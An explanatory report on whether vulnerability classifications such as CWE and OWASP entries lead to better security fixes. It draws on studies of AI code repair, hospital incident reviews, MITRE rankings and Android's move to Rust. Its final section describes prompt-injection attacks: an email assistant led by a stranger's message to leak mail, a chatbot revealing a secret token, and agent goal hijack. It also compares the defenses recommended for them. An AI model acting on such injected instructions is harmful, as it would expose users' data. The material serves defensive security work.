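Researchers can test labels more directly on AI models by asking a model to repair the same code with and without the label. In *Code Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Model using Context-Aware Prompt Tuning*, Khan, Liu and Gao (2024) gave GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, 156 pieces of code with various buffer overflows. It repaired 24 when the prompt did not mention a flaw, 31 when the prompt mentioned one, and 48 when the prompt named the type of flaw. Naming the type therefore added 17 repairs, or 11 percentage points, compared with only mentioning that a flaw existed.

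The benefit varied with the type of flaw. Naming the type raised the number of repaired divide-by-zero errors from 4 to 8 out of 22. For SQL injection, the number of repairs fell from 15 to 14, perhaps because the database commands in the code already made the problem obvious. Khan and colleagues then gave Copilot more detail about each buffer overflow, such as which buffer overflowed and where the check should go, and the repair rate rose to 63%. But Copilot also got repeated attempts, and people could correct its mistakes, so the extra detail probably does not explain the whole improvement.

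*VulnRepairEval* (2025) found no consistent benefit from suggesting a possible vulnerability type in the prompt. It tested models on 23 real vulnerabilities in Python projects and counted a repair as successful if a working exploit failed afterwards. With the hint, two models did slightly better, while others did the same or worse, DeepSeek V3 notably so. The hint may have led some models to ignore other relevant code. The sample was also very small, and the best model fixed only 5 of the 23 without a hint, so one extra success or failure could look like an effect.

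*Multi-LLM Collaboration + Data-Centric Innovation = 2x Better Vulnerability Repair* (2024) describes a larger test of VulMaster, a repair program trained on thousands of past fixes. VulMaster exactly reproduced the human repair in 20.0% of 1,612 test cases when it had information from CWE and in 18.9% when it did not, a difference of about 18 repairs. That information included the name of the weakness, examples of vulnerable code and ChatGPT's fixes for those examples, so the name alone may have contributed even less. The percentages also exclude any good repairs that differed from the human one.

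All these models are old by now, and newer ones can probably recognize more types of flaw without help. The tests also measure only whether a patch works, not what kind of defense it is, and better models would not change that. In *VulnRepairEval*, DeepSeek V3 did best when it could explore the code and try repairs in several steps. It tended to filter the input, which blocked the exploits but did not always remove the root cause. The models also mostly saw one file at a time, so they had little opportunity to change permissions elsewhere in the system. A benchmark like this could not show a label leading to an architectural defense.

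The advice that comes with a label may matter more than the label. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) compared raw warnings from a code scanner with feedback that explained the problem. In one example, an attacker could use a crafted file name to reach files outside a permitted folder. Models given only the warning made changes that looked protective but still let the program reach files outside the folder. Feedback that explained the problem led to more reliable repairs.

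Research on writing new code gives similar results. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) summarizes several studies in which guidance about specific CWE entries worked better than general instructions to write secure code. One method reduced vulnerabilities by 94.5% on a common set of test tasks. It combined CWE advice with general security rules and safeguards for each programming language, so it is unclear how much the CWE advice contributed.

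A label can also help decide who should make or check a repair. In *Why LLMs Fail* (2026), models fixed 45% of flaws that trapped a program in an endless loop but none of those labelled "improper input validation". For permission flaws, 35% of the patches left the program working but still insecure, about three times the overall rate. The paper suggests using different repair strategies for different types of flaw and having people concentrate on access control and input validation. It did not test whether this would improve repairs, and "improper input validation" is so broad a label that it may cover mostly hard cases.

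Some researchers are trying labels designed to help with repairs. *Not Just Any Example* (2026) classifies a flaw by the security requirement a program violated, such as keeping data within the limits of its memory. A flaw in the image program ImageMagick gets two labels, one for a number that grew too large and another for the write outside the buffer that followed. A programmer who sees both labels knows two places where a fix could go. But 26% of the 3,888 vulnerability descriptions received no label, mostly because they did not specify which requirement the program had violated.

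### Grading the remedy in hospitals

Hospitals can grade proposed remedies as well as classify causes. A scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs rates actions as strong, medium or weak, mainly by how much they depend on people changing their behavior. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* gives the example of a hospital changing its electronic records so that only a sufficiently senior doctor can authorize changes to the criteria for an emergency call, which is a strong action. Reviewing a program of safety meetings is a medium action, and training is a weak one. On a similar scale for AI, removing the email assistant's ability to send mail would be strong, while training it to ignore attackers would be weaker because that fix would still depend on the model's behavior.

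Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, reviewed 11 studies of hospital investigations and extracted 4,579 recommendations. Only 223 were strong, which is 4.9% of the total, or 6.8% of those that fitted the scale's original categories. Just 16 were engineering controls that force people to do something the safe way, probably the closest equivalent to an architectural defense. Nine of the 11 studies used root cause analysis, a structured method for tracing an incident to its causes, so looking for root causes evidently does not guarantee strong remedies. None reported using any specific method to turn causes into recommendations.

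*Our first review*, a study of Hong Kong's public hospitals, classified the causes in finished investigation reports and graded the recommendations. Many of the causes concerned staff behavior, and most of the recommendations were weak. This could be because blaming behavior leads to retraining, or because investigators who planned to recommend retraining described the cause to match. The researchers added the classifications and grades afterwards, so neither could have influenced the hospitals' choices. *Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports* found that most proposals in less formal reports were also weak or vague, or lacked a specific action.

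None of these studies compared hospitals that classified causes with hospitals that graded actions before choosing them, so they cannot show which practice leads hospitals to choose strong remedies more often. Grading seems more promising because it applies directly to the choice of remedy. A committee that has classified the cause as "inadequate training" has a reason to settle for retraining the staff, but having to grade that remedy "weak" would give it a reason to look for something better. The grade reflects only the type of action, though, not whether the hospital carried it out or whether it worked. Lea and colleagues found little evidence that the investigations or their recommendations made care safer.

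### How to test this on an AI incident

None of the experiments above gave people the same AI incident under different labels and recorded which defense they chose. The email assistant's leak, with its two competing CWE labels, would be a good case for such a test.

The participants should be developers who build applications with language models, since accident investigators and construction staff may respond to categories differently. All would receive the same description of the leak and a working copy of the assistant. The experimenter would randomly assign them to three groups. One would see the incident labeled CWE-1427, the entry on building prompts from outside text, another would see it labeled CWE-250, the entry on unnecessary privileges, and the third would see no label. Half of each labeled group would see only the entry's name, and the other half would also see its advice.

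Participants would then have a few hours to implement a defense, which is too little time to do everything. Assessors who did not know the labels could classify each defense by replacing the model's output with the attacker's chosen commands and checking whether any mail left the system. If none did, the defense would be architectural. If any did, the assessors could restore the model and test whether the defense at least stopped the original attack. This would be more informative than asking participants what they recommend, and it would avoid counting a filter and a permission change as the same success.

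The experiment could also record how participants investigate. In *Using simulated investigations for accident investigation studies*, Woodcock, Drury and colleagues (2005) developed exercises in which investigators decide what information to request, as they would in real work. In the AI version, participants could ask for the assistant's logs, prompts or permission settings. If participants given the label about prompts seldom asked for the permission settings, the label would have affected their choice of fix by narrowing what they investigated.

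Suppose 30% of developers chose an architectural defense under one label and 50% under the other. An experiment would need about 93 people per label to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the shares were 30% and 40%, it would need about 356 per label. Running the same test on AI coding agents would cost far less, but the result might not apply to human developers.

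If the label changed which defense participants chose only when they also saw the catalogue's advice, MITRE could probably influence more repairs by improving that advice than analysts could by choosing labels more carefully. If the label alone had an effect, accurate labelling would matter even for developers who never open the catalogue.

A company could then run a trial on its own incidents. When two labels were defensible, it would choose one at random before assigning the ticket, then check several months later what its engineers had shipped. Unlike the laboratory version, this trial would include the pressures that the Swedish investigators described.

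## Long-run software records: did classification change what got fixed?

An experiment can isolate the effect of a label, but it usually ends within hours, while a company may need years to redesign a product. MITRE has published its catalogue of weaknesses since 2006 and a list of the most dangerous ones since 2009. If naming a weakness makes it rarer, vulnerability records should show some sign of it by now. But these records are hard to interpret because programming languages, attackers' habits and MITRE's counting rules all changed over the same period.

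### How MITRE ranks weaknesses

The first Top 25 reflected a consensus of vulnerability researchers and used no scores, according to Joe Jarzombek, a CWE board member. MITRE introduced a formula in 2019. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) gives the current version, which multiplies how often a weakness occurs by how severe its vulnerabilities are on average:

frequency = (weakness's count − lowest count) / (highest count − lowest count)

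severity = (weakness's average CVSS score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

danger score = frequency × severity × 100

Suppose counts run from 0 to 4,000 records and severity scores from 2 to 10. Scaled from 0 to 1, a common weakness with 4,000 records and an average severity of 6 has a frequency of 1 and a severity of 0.5, so it scores 50. A rarer one with 400 records and an average severity of 9 has a frequency of 0.1 and a severity of 0.875, so it scores about 9. Even with the maximum severity, the rarer weakness would score only 10.

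This imbalance also appears in real data. In *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses*, Galhardo, Mell and colleagues (2020) applied the formula to 17,308 vulnerabilities from 2019. They compared lists of various lengths. The formula's list differed from a list ranked by frequency by at most three entries, but from a list ranked by severity by as many as 23. Only one of the ten most severe weaknesses made the formula's top 20. This happened because a few weaknesses are extremely common and most are rare, while average severity varies much less.

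Galhardo and colleagues, some of whom worked at NIST, proposed taking the logarithm of the count twice, which brings the common and rare weaknesses closer together. In the example above, the rarer weakness's frequency rises from 0.1 to about 0.85. They also rescaled severity to run from the lowest average to the highest. If those averages are 4 and 9, the common weakness scores 40 and the rarer one about 85, which reverses their order.

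MITRE still used the original formula in 2025. It argues that the list should not highlight mistakes developers rarely make, which is reasonable if the goal is to reduce the number of vulnerabilities. But a manager who takes "most dangerous" literally could spend too much on common, moderate flaws. *A Suite of Metrics for Calculating the Most Significant Security Relevant Software Flaw Types* (2020) found that the top-ranked weaknesses varied with the metric and the part of CWE it was applied to.

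The ranking also differs from what attackers exploit. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Jarzombek pointed out that seven of the 25 weaknesses on the 2025 list had no associated entries there. By his count, the top two weaknesses on the list, cross-site scripting and SQL injection, had seven and four entries, while command injection had 20. MITRE (2026) has since published a separate top ten based on 182 exploited vulnerabilities.

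### Names that stay on the list

MITRE's *Stubborn Weaknesses in the CWE Top 25* (2023) identifies 15 weaknesses that appeared on the list every year from 2019 to 2023, including all of the top nine in 2023. Jarzombek found that five weaknesses from the 2009 list were still there in 2025: improper input validation, command injection, cross-site scripting, SQL injection and cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site. He asked at what point shipping software with such flaws becomes negligence.

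MITRE's formula is probably not the only reason the same names recur. In *A Decade of Reoccurring Software Weaknesses*, Gueye, Galhardo and colleagues (2021) studied ten years of data using a metric that corrects for the bias toward frequency. Gueye, Galhardo and Bojanova later extended that work in *Critical Software Security Weaknesses*, looking closely at injection and memory flaws.

But a ranking is a poor test of whether naming weaknesses reduces them, because it always has 25 entries and their order would stay the same if every weakness became half as common. Raw counts are not much better. Submissions to CVE more than tripled between 2020 and 2025, so a weakness could become rarer in each program while its count increased. The number of flaws per million lines of code would be a better measure, but CVE does not record it.

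Even a large fall in rank can be misleading. CWE-119, the broad class for operations outside the bounds of a memory buffer, fell from first in 2019 to 17th in 2023. MITRE called the fall encouraging and suggested that increased attention to memory safety could be responsible. But MITRE discourages analysts from using CWE-119, and in 2023 the more specific "out-of-bounds write" ranked first. Analysts may have been choosing narrower labels for the same mistakes.

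A rise in the rankings can be equally ambiguous. MITRE (2023) reports that missing authorization was 36th in 2019, entered the Top 25 in 2020 and reached 11th by 2023. The weakness evidently persisted after it was listed, but the publicity may also have encouraged researchers to look for it, so the list itself could have raised the count.

### When the counting rules change

The total number of labels in the Top 25 fell by 28% between the 2023 and 2024 lists, then rose by 43% in 2025. MITRE had changed how it collected and checked the labels, and many were missing in 2024, so these swings almost certainly don't reflect changes that large in how safe software was.

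| List | Labels in the Top 25 | How the labels were produced |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 27,347 | MITRE's team corrected many commonly misused labels and traced chains of weaknesses |
| 2024 | 19,797 | Many records had no NVD label, and MITRE relied more on CNAs to check the rest |
| 2025 | 28,336 | More CNAs supplied labels, and MITRE stopped converting them to a simplified list |

The number of records labelled as out-of-bounds writes fell by more than 2,000 in the 2024 data. MITRE's *2024 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2024) suggests that missing NVD labels may explain the lower counts. MITRE thought the missing labels probably resembled the others, in which case the ranks would change little. That assumption is doubtful because Nong and colleagues' audit suggested that different CNAs handle different kinds of flaws. If the CNAs that relied on NVD for labels handled more memory flaws than the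 rest, those flaws would fall in the ranking.

The ranking also depends on whether analysts trace chains of weaknesses, because every weakness they record in a chain counts toward it. MITRE's team traced these chains in 2022 and 2023, but few CNAs do. MITRE thinks this may be a major reason why integer overflow, improper input validation and race conditions fell in the 2024 ranking.

Until 2025, MITRE converted each label to the nearest match in NVD's simplified list of about 130 weaknesses. It excluded a label if no broader entry on that list applied. Four weaknesses became eligible for the Top 25 ranking only when this practice ended. The change probably also explains why improper privilege management left the ranking.

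MITRE also flagged 9,468 records in the 2025 data, or 24% of the total, because their labels were too abstract, commonly misused or inconsistent with keywords in the description. A language model with access to the whole CWE catalogue suggested alternatives, and MITRE asked 281 CNAs to review their own records. The CNAs responded about 2,459 records. MITRE then examined some of the remainder, including 1,884 records from one CNA that often listed both a precise label and its broader parent. Removing the parent labels noticeably changed the ranking. By MITRE's figures, more than 4,000 of the flagged records may have kept their original labels without anyone reviewing them.

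These changes make trends difficult to measure, but they could help researchers test whether the list influences repairs. If companies follow the list closely, they should now spend less effort on improper privilege management than they would have otherwise. Researchers could compare the effort spent on that weakness with the effort spent on weaknesses whose rank barely moved. They could also check whether companies treat weaknesses just above and just below the cutoff differently, since MITRE also publishes those ranked 26th to 40th.

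### SQL injection

A program that looks up customers by name might build a database command by adding whatever a visitor types to some fixed text:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '[visitor's text]'`

If the visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the first quotation mark closes the name early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every customer. A programmer could patch that field by removing quotation marks, but would have to remember to protect every other field, and some attacks do not need quotation marks.

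With a parameterised query, the program sends the command with a placeholder, such as `WHERE name = ?`, and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database has already determined the structure of the command, so it looks for a customer named `' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody. Using such a query in one place is still a local repair. It becomes an architectural defense if, for example, the company's database library rejects commands built any other way.

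David C writes, without giving figures, that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and that the flaw is now rarely seen in websites. But SQL injection ranked third on MITRE's 2023 list and second in 2025, when it had almost 1,000 more records than the year before. CISA also listed a 2026 SQL injection flaw in a product from the security company Fortinet among the flaws that attackers had exploited.

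Both accounts could be right. CVE mostly covers published products, and Summers told Help Net Security that much custom-built software never receives a CVE identifier. A retailer could remove SQL injection from its own website without changing MITRE's count, while a flaw in a plugin would add one to the count whether the plugin had ten users or ten million.

The label probably did not start the shift to safer queries. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, years before CWE existed, and David C attributes the improvement to a decade of compromises and data leaks, which led to better defaults. A common name for the attack must have helped people discuss it, but that name did not come from CWE.

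CWE has also changed its title for the weakness. The 2009 list called it "Failure to Preserve SQL Query Structure", which fits parameterised queries well. The current title, "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command", sounds more like advice to filter out quotation marks. If titles strongly influenced repairs, the new wording should have encouraged filtering. David C's account suggests that parameterised queries, the better approach, spread anyway, although the article does not examine the effect of titles. A study of repairs before and after the change could examine that effect.

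### Cross-site scripting

Suppose an attacker posts a comment containing a script. A website can stop the script from running in readers' browsers by escaping the comment, which means replacing characters such as angle brackets with codes that the browser displays as ordinary text. Many web frameworks, including Django and React, now do this by default. This default is an architectural defense because it usually protects the site even when a programmer forgets about the problem.

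The protection is incomplete. Programmers can turn off escaping to display formatted text, and the usual escaping may not be safe for text placed inside a link or script. Older code may not use such a framework.

Cross-site scripting came second on the 2023 list and first in 2024 and 2025. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that it had over 3,000 more records in 2025 than in 2024, partly because there were more CVE records overall and more of them had labels. As with SQL injection, the increase does not show that a typical website became less safe.

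Many of the new records may come from software without safe defaults, such as WordPress plugins written in PHP, which does not automatically escape the text it prints. The Top 25 alone therefore cannot show how much the frameworks helped. A useful test would compare the number of cross-site scripting flaws in similar applications with and without automatic escaping.

It also provides no evidence that CWE prompted framework developers to change their defaults. Cross-site scripting does show that accurate labels are not enough to make a flaw rare, because it still tops the list despite having one of the highest rates of exact matches in Nong and colleagues' audit.

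Cross-site scripting's high rank may even direct effort to the wrong place. Sachin Kode of the security company ArmourCode says it is near the bottom of the weaknesses attackers exploit to compromise systems (quoted in Lagonsin, 2026, *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits*). A company that wants to prevent the most serious attacks might do better to start with command injection or memory flaws.

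### Memory safety in Android

Memory-safety flaws let a program read or write memory it should not, as the finger server did in 1988. They are common in C and C++, which leave much of the checking to the programmer. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of them by rejecting unsafe code before it runs or stopping the program when it tries to access memory outside a buffer.

Google's Android team began prioritizing memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. Google (2024) reports that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% over six years. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, puts the share below 20% in 2025, based on nearly a full year of data. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell significantly, according to Help Net Security's *The number of Android memory safety vulnerabilities has tumbled, and here’s why*, so the share did not fall just because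 other flaws became more common.

Google achieved this without rewriting all its old code. The company explained, according to Cybersecurity Dive, that the problem is overwhelmingly in new code and that existing code becomes safer with time. If developers stop adding memory flaws and keep fixing old ones, the total will decline even though much of the C and C++ remains.

Vander Stoep also compares the languages by flaws per million lines of code. Android had about 5 million lines of Rust and one potential memory-safety vulnerability, which the team fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for C and C++. The true gap is probably smaller, since researchers have had much longer to find flaws in the older code. But even if another 100 turned up in the Rust code, its rate would be about 20 per million lines, still roughly 50 times lower than the rate for C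 and C++.

The one potential vulnerability was a buffer overflow in an image library called CrabbyAVIF. Rust had not prevented the mistake, because it lets programmers bypass some of its checks in code marked "unsafe". But Android's memory allocator, Scudo, had placed protected areas around the relevant blocks of memory, so the overflow caused a crash and an attacker could not have exploited it.

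Google had reasons other than security to continue using Rust. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and developers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size made by overlapping groups of developers, which makes the comparison fairer. Still, Google did not assign the languages at random, so developers may have chosen Rust for work that suited it.

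The Android team says it changed languages because memory-safety flaws were becoming more expensive and complicated to manage. It must have grouped the flaws somehow to know that, so classification probably helped it notice the trend. But the team may not have needed CWE or been responding to its rankings. Later government campaigns cannot explain the decision. The White House called for wider adoption of memory-safe languages in 2024, about five years after Android's shift began.

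Android provides the best evidence here that a design change reduced a class of flaws, because Google reports both the change and the results over several years. The evidence that a classification label led to the change is much weaker.

### Broad groupings and narrow labels

The category "memory safety" may have encouraged redesign because it groups flaws that otherwise seem to need separate repairs. A programmer who sees "out-of-bounds write" may add a length check, and one who sees "use after free" may change when the program releases memory. Together, these flaws make a stronger case for switching to a different programming language.

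A grouping, whether broad or narrow, seems more likely to support redesign when one defense can prevent most of the flaws in it. "Improper input validation" is broad, but no single redesign could fix everything it covers. SQL injection and cross-site scripting are much narrower, yet each has a design-level defense that works across many programs. Narrower permissions are likely to help in most cases of excess privilege, although a company still has to decide which permissions each program needs.

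MITRE's informal grouping of its 15 stubborn weaknesses separates two flaws that memory-safe languages can prevent. It puts out-of-bounds writes among the flaws associated with languages that have weak memory management, but puts out-of-bounds reads with errors in processing untrusted data. A company that counted only the first group would underestimate how much it could gain by switching to a memory-safe language.

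These three histories cannot show whether broad groupings generally lead to better fixes, because all three involve classes for which engineers found good design-level defenses. A fair test would also include broad groupings that never led to a redesign and narrow labels that developers handled one patch at a time.

### Government campaigns, contracts and deadlines

In 2024 and 2025, CISA issued a series of alerts asking vendors to eliminate whole classes of flaws, including SQL injection, cross-site scripting and buffer overflows, rather than just patch individual flaws. The SQL injection alert used a familiar label and recommended a design-level remedy, parameterised queries. SQL injection and cross-site scripting both had more records on MITRE's next list, but this is weak evidence that the alerts failed, because companies had little time to respond and the overall number of records was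 growing.

In August 2026 CISA made a similar case in a review of the previous two fiscal years. According to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026), 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities involve weaknesses that MITRE calls stubborn. Lagonsin gives the same percentage but applies it to flaws that MITRE described in 2007 as "unforgivable", meaning well-known mistakes that are easy to avoid. The two categories overlap but differ, so at least one report is probably wrong about what the figure measures.

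If it does refer to the stubborn weaknesses, it is weak evidence of whether naming them worked. They are on the Top 25 largely because they are common, so they would probably account for many exploited flaws too. A change in their share over time would be better evidence, provided the labelling rules stayed the same.

CISA says these flaws persist because of organizational culture rather than a lack of technical solutions. Kode similarly describes "an incentive and execution gap" and says companies know how to prevent many of these flaws but put speed and new features first. If so, better labels would help less than making companies lose more when they ship insecure software. Help Net Security notes that CISA does not explain in its review why years of voluntary security pledges have produced disappointing results.

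Customers could provide some of that pressure. CISA's *2024 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2024) recommends that buyers use the list as a benchmark when evaluating vendors, and CISA's guidance encourages them to make security a condition of the contract. Buyers could ask which classes of flaws a vendor has eliminated. A vendor might respond by redesigning its product, or by fixing only what the customer's scanner detects. CISA's recommendations do not show which response is more common or how many buyers follow them.

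The evidence that companies use CWE is stronger than the evidence that using it changes their repairs. Summers says CWE has long been part of secure coding guidance, internal training and code scanners. Researchers could measure its effect when a scanner adds a new CWE category, but they would need to examine the repairs as well as count them, since a length check may clear the scanner's warning while leaving the design unchanged.

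The available data on repair times are less helpful. Cyentia's *State of Software Security, Vol. 10*, produced with the code-scanning company Veracode, found that the median time to fix a flaw was 59 days, the same as in the first report a decade earlier, even though awareness of software security had grown considerably. But this median covers all flaws, so repairs could have become faster for some types and slower for others.

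Even repair times broken down by weakness type would need careful interpretation. A local patch may take an afternoon, while changing permissions across a product could take months. If better labels encouraged companies to redesign their software, the median repair time might increase. Researchers would need to record how long each repair took and whether the same type of flaw came back.

Under current federal rules, weakness types play little role in deciding what to patch first. NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*, which reproduces a CISA announcement, lists the four factors in a 2026 directive to federal agencies: whether the vulnerable system is exposed, whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw, whether they could automate an attack, and how much technical damage it could do. Kovacs (2026), in *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*, links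 the end of CISA's weekly bulletin to the same change in priorities. These priorities make sense for agencies that need to install patches quickly, but they give software makers no particular reason to address a recurring weakness.

### MITRE's case for prevention

In MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* (2026), Summers distinguishes remediation, which fixes a specific vulnerability, from prevention, which stops the same kind of weakness from recurring. He argues that removing an underlying weakness can prevent many future vulnerabilities and reduce security teams' work. He suggests that organizations start with the weaknesses that occur most often or do the most damage.

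Suppose a company spends three engineer-days on each of 20 similar flaws a year, and a redesign that would prevent them takes 150 engineer-days. The redesign would save that much work in two and a half years. But if analysts file half the flaws under an unrelated label, a manager may see only ten and conclude that it would take five years. Accurate labels could therefore change the decision even if nobody reads CWE's advice. They would matter less if the company already knew about the pattern or could not spare the engineers.

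This argument convincingly explains how labels could help, but MITRE's adoption data do not test it. The share of CVE records with a CWE label from the publishing CNA rose from 53% in the 2024 dataset to 67% in 2025. Over the same period, the share of Top 25 labels that MITRE discourages fell from about 10% to 5%. Part of that fall may be due to MITRE itself, which removed many broad labels from one large CNA's records before calculating the ranking.

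Both figures measure how organizations label vulnerabilities, but a company could label every flaw correctly and still ship the same mistakes. "Measuring CWE Adoption to Enable Prevention", an April 2026 vulnerability conference talk listed in MITRE's news, presents adoption as a step toward prevention. MITRE could test this by following vendors that begin to label root causes and comparing them with similar vendors that do not. The useful measures would be how many flaws of each type the vendors introduce per million lines of new code, and whether they change their designs or only patch the flaws they find.

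## Prompt injection under different classifications: recommended defenses and test results

MITRE's case for prevention depends on someone knowing how to prevent the weakness. Developers had parameterized queries for SQL injection, but nobody has found an equivalent for prompt injection. Ariel Fogel, an OWASP researcher, called it an "unresolved problem" at a June 2026 conference (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Security organizations disagree about what kind of flaw it is, and they recommend different defenses. The same people usually wrote both the classification and the advice, so the documents cannot show that the classification led to the advice. They do show what a developer would read after looking up each label, and tests of the defenses suggest how much the difference matters.

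### A kind of command injection

MITRE treats prompt injection as a kind of command injection. MITRE's *CWE-1427* is a base-level entry under CWE-77, the class for programs that let outside input change the meaning of a command. In version 4.19.1, from January 2026, MITRE listed five distinct mitigations:

- Sanitize any input that users control, and treat it as untrusted (effectiveness "High").
- Build prompts so that the model can tell the developer's instructions from the user's input ("Moderate").
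- Train the model on examples that teach it to protect secrets and disregard malicious input (no rating).
- Fine-tune the model to handle dangerous input better (no rating).
- Run a separate component, often called a guardrail, that monitors the model's output (no rating).

None of these defenses would remove the email assistant's ability to send mail. According to CVE Find's *CWE-1427 Detail* (2024), MITRE revised the entry on April 30, 2026, and the ratings may have changed then or in CWE 5.0.

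The "High" rating is hard to reconcile with MITRE's statement that a model often cannot distinguish the malicious parts of a prompt from the rest. MITRE cites no test results for either rating. The confidence may come from its first worked example, in which an application asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries and an attacker adds an extra instruction after one of the numbers. MITRE fixes this by accepting only "CWE-" followed by digits. That should work extremely well because every legitimate input has the same short format. A program cannot check emails this way because they have no such format.

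In the second example, a joke-telling chatbot has a secret token in its instructions and reveals it when a user asks. MITRE's corrected version tells the chatbot to refuse such requests, which MITRE says "significantly" reduces the risk. MITRE adds that the developer could keep secrets out of the instructions. Only that change guarantees that the chatbot can't reveal the token, yet MITRE presents it as a further step.

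MITRE also calls the consequences of prompt injection "entirely contextual". The same flaw might produce an offensive sentence in one product and let an attacker run code in another that sends the model's output to a code interpreter. This is a good reason to change the surrounding system, but none of the listed mitigations does that.

It is also unclear whether the email assistant's leak belongs under CWE-1427. In a comment for analysts, MITRE says the root cause might be a different weakness if a product builds prompts from third-party sources it should not have trusted, as can happen in indirect prompt injection. MITRE makes the same exception for jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to ignore its restrictions. The leak is an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker's text arrives in a message rather than from the user. But the entry's main description covers outside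 sources such as Wikipedia, so an analyst could defend either choice. MITRE does not say which other weakness to use.

A developer who looks for countermeasures elsewhere in MITRE's material may find none. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, has a page for each weakness, but its page for CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, lists no related defenses. MITRE labels the page experimental, so the list is probably unfinished.

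### An inherently confusable deputy

In the article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that treating prompt injection like SQL injection is dangerous. The argument has three steps:

1. SQL injection, cross-site scripting and buffer overflows all let an attacker's data act as instructions. Engineers can stop them because the computer handles data and instructions differently.
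2. A language model makes no such distinction. Detecting injections, training models to favor the developer's instructions and marking outside text as data all try to add it. They can make attacks harder but may never stop them all.
3. Designers should therefore treat the model as "inherently confusable" and limit what it can do once an attacker has confused it.

The second step is the most debatable. A model might learn to separate instructions from data reliably enough for most purposes, even though nothing in its structure forces it to. David C writes only that there is "a good chance" that developers will never properly mitigate the flaw. The argument is stronger as a claim about guarantees. Training can make failures rare, but a designer who needs to rule out an action entirely has to block it outside the model.

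David C asks designers to imagine giving the attacker direct access to every tool the model can use. For the email assistant, that would mean letting a stranger search the inbox and send messages from it. The most important protections are "deterministic", meaning ordinary code that applies the same rule whatever the model writes. If the remaining risk is too high, David C says the task may not suit a language model. That option would rule out some products, and CWE-1427's list has no equivalent.

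The article also recommends making developers aware of the problem, marking outside text (for example with XML tags) and monitoring the system. Monitoring may work because attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a series of failed tool calls could reveal the attack before it succeeds. David C recommends marking to make attacks harder and warns readers about any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

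David C links to CWE-441, the CWE entry for the confused deputy. In it, MITRE says an intermediary should preserve the identity of whoever started a request and pass it on to the target. For the email assistant, this would mean treating any action prompted by a stranger's message as the stranger's own request. The mail service would then refuse to send anything, since strangers have no right to use the account. David C cites a very similar rule, under which a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is reading.

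### OWASP's lists

OWASP also names the flaw after the attack, but much of its advice concerns the surrounding system. Three of the seven recommendations in its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* are model-level defenses: constraining the model through its instructions, filtering its input and output, and marking outside content as untrusted. Another three are architectural: checking the format of the output with ordinary code, giving the application as few privileges as possible, and requiring human approval for risky actions. The remaining recommendation is to test the system by attacking it.

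The 2026 edition puts more weight on architecture. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP now tells designers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict what the model may do and where its output may go. Invicti quotes a blunter version: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Superblocks (2026), in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, summarizes the recommended defenses as separating types of input, giving tools only the privileges they need, and having a person approve consequential actions.

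MITRE and OWASP both describe the flaw as injection, but OWASP's entry covers permissions and MITRE's CWE-1427 does not. This is evidence against a strict link between a flaw's category and the advice given for it.

OWASP's separate category for excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third in 2026, leads even more directly to architectural defenses. Respan (2026) explains that it covers damaging actions whatever their cause, including an attack, an ambiguous request or the model's own error. A developer can therefore start on a repair without identifying the cause. According to Respan, OWASP recommends narrowing tools and permissions, keeping credentials in trusted code, and having a policy engine with fixed rules check each privileged action just before it happens. In the email assistant, such an engine could block messages to anyone the user had not named.

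OWASP reuses its category numbers, which can cause some confusion. LLM06 meant "excessive agency" in 2025 but now means "unbounded consumption", which concerns runaway computing costs. If someone recorded the email leak as "LLM06" without the year, a colleague could end up reading advice on rate limits and spending caps. The colleague would probably notice the mistake, but an automated system that looked up advice by number might not.

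OWASP (2025) also published a list for agents in December 2025. Its list for language-model applications covers models that serve as components of a program, while the agent list covers models that act, using tools and keeping memories between sessions. The first entry on the agent list, "agent goal hijack", includes injected instructions that give an agent a new objective. For this entry, OWASP recommends input screening, least privilege, human approval and monitoring. Respan notes that many incidents fall on the boundary between the two lists and that OWASP advises reading both. The email leak could reasonably be classified as prompt injection, excessive agency or goal hijack, and all three entries include advice on privileges.

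OWASP's 2026 list for applications has an appendix that links its risks to nine other frameworks, including CWE and ATLAS. These links could help a company combine its records, but the frameworks' advice still differs. OWASP's prompt injection entry advises developers to limit privileges, while CWE-1427 advises them to sanitize input. OWASP (2026) counted more than 10,000 downloads of the list in the first 48 hours, but this does not show how many led to product changes.

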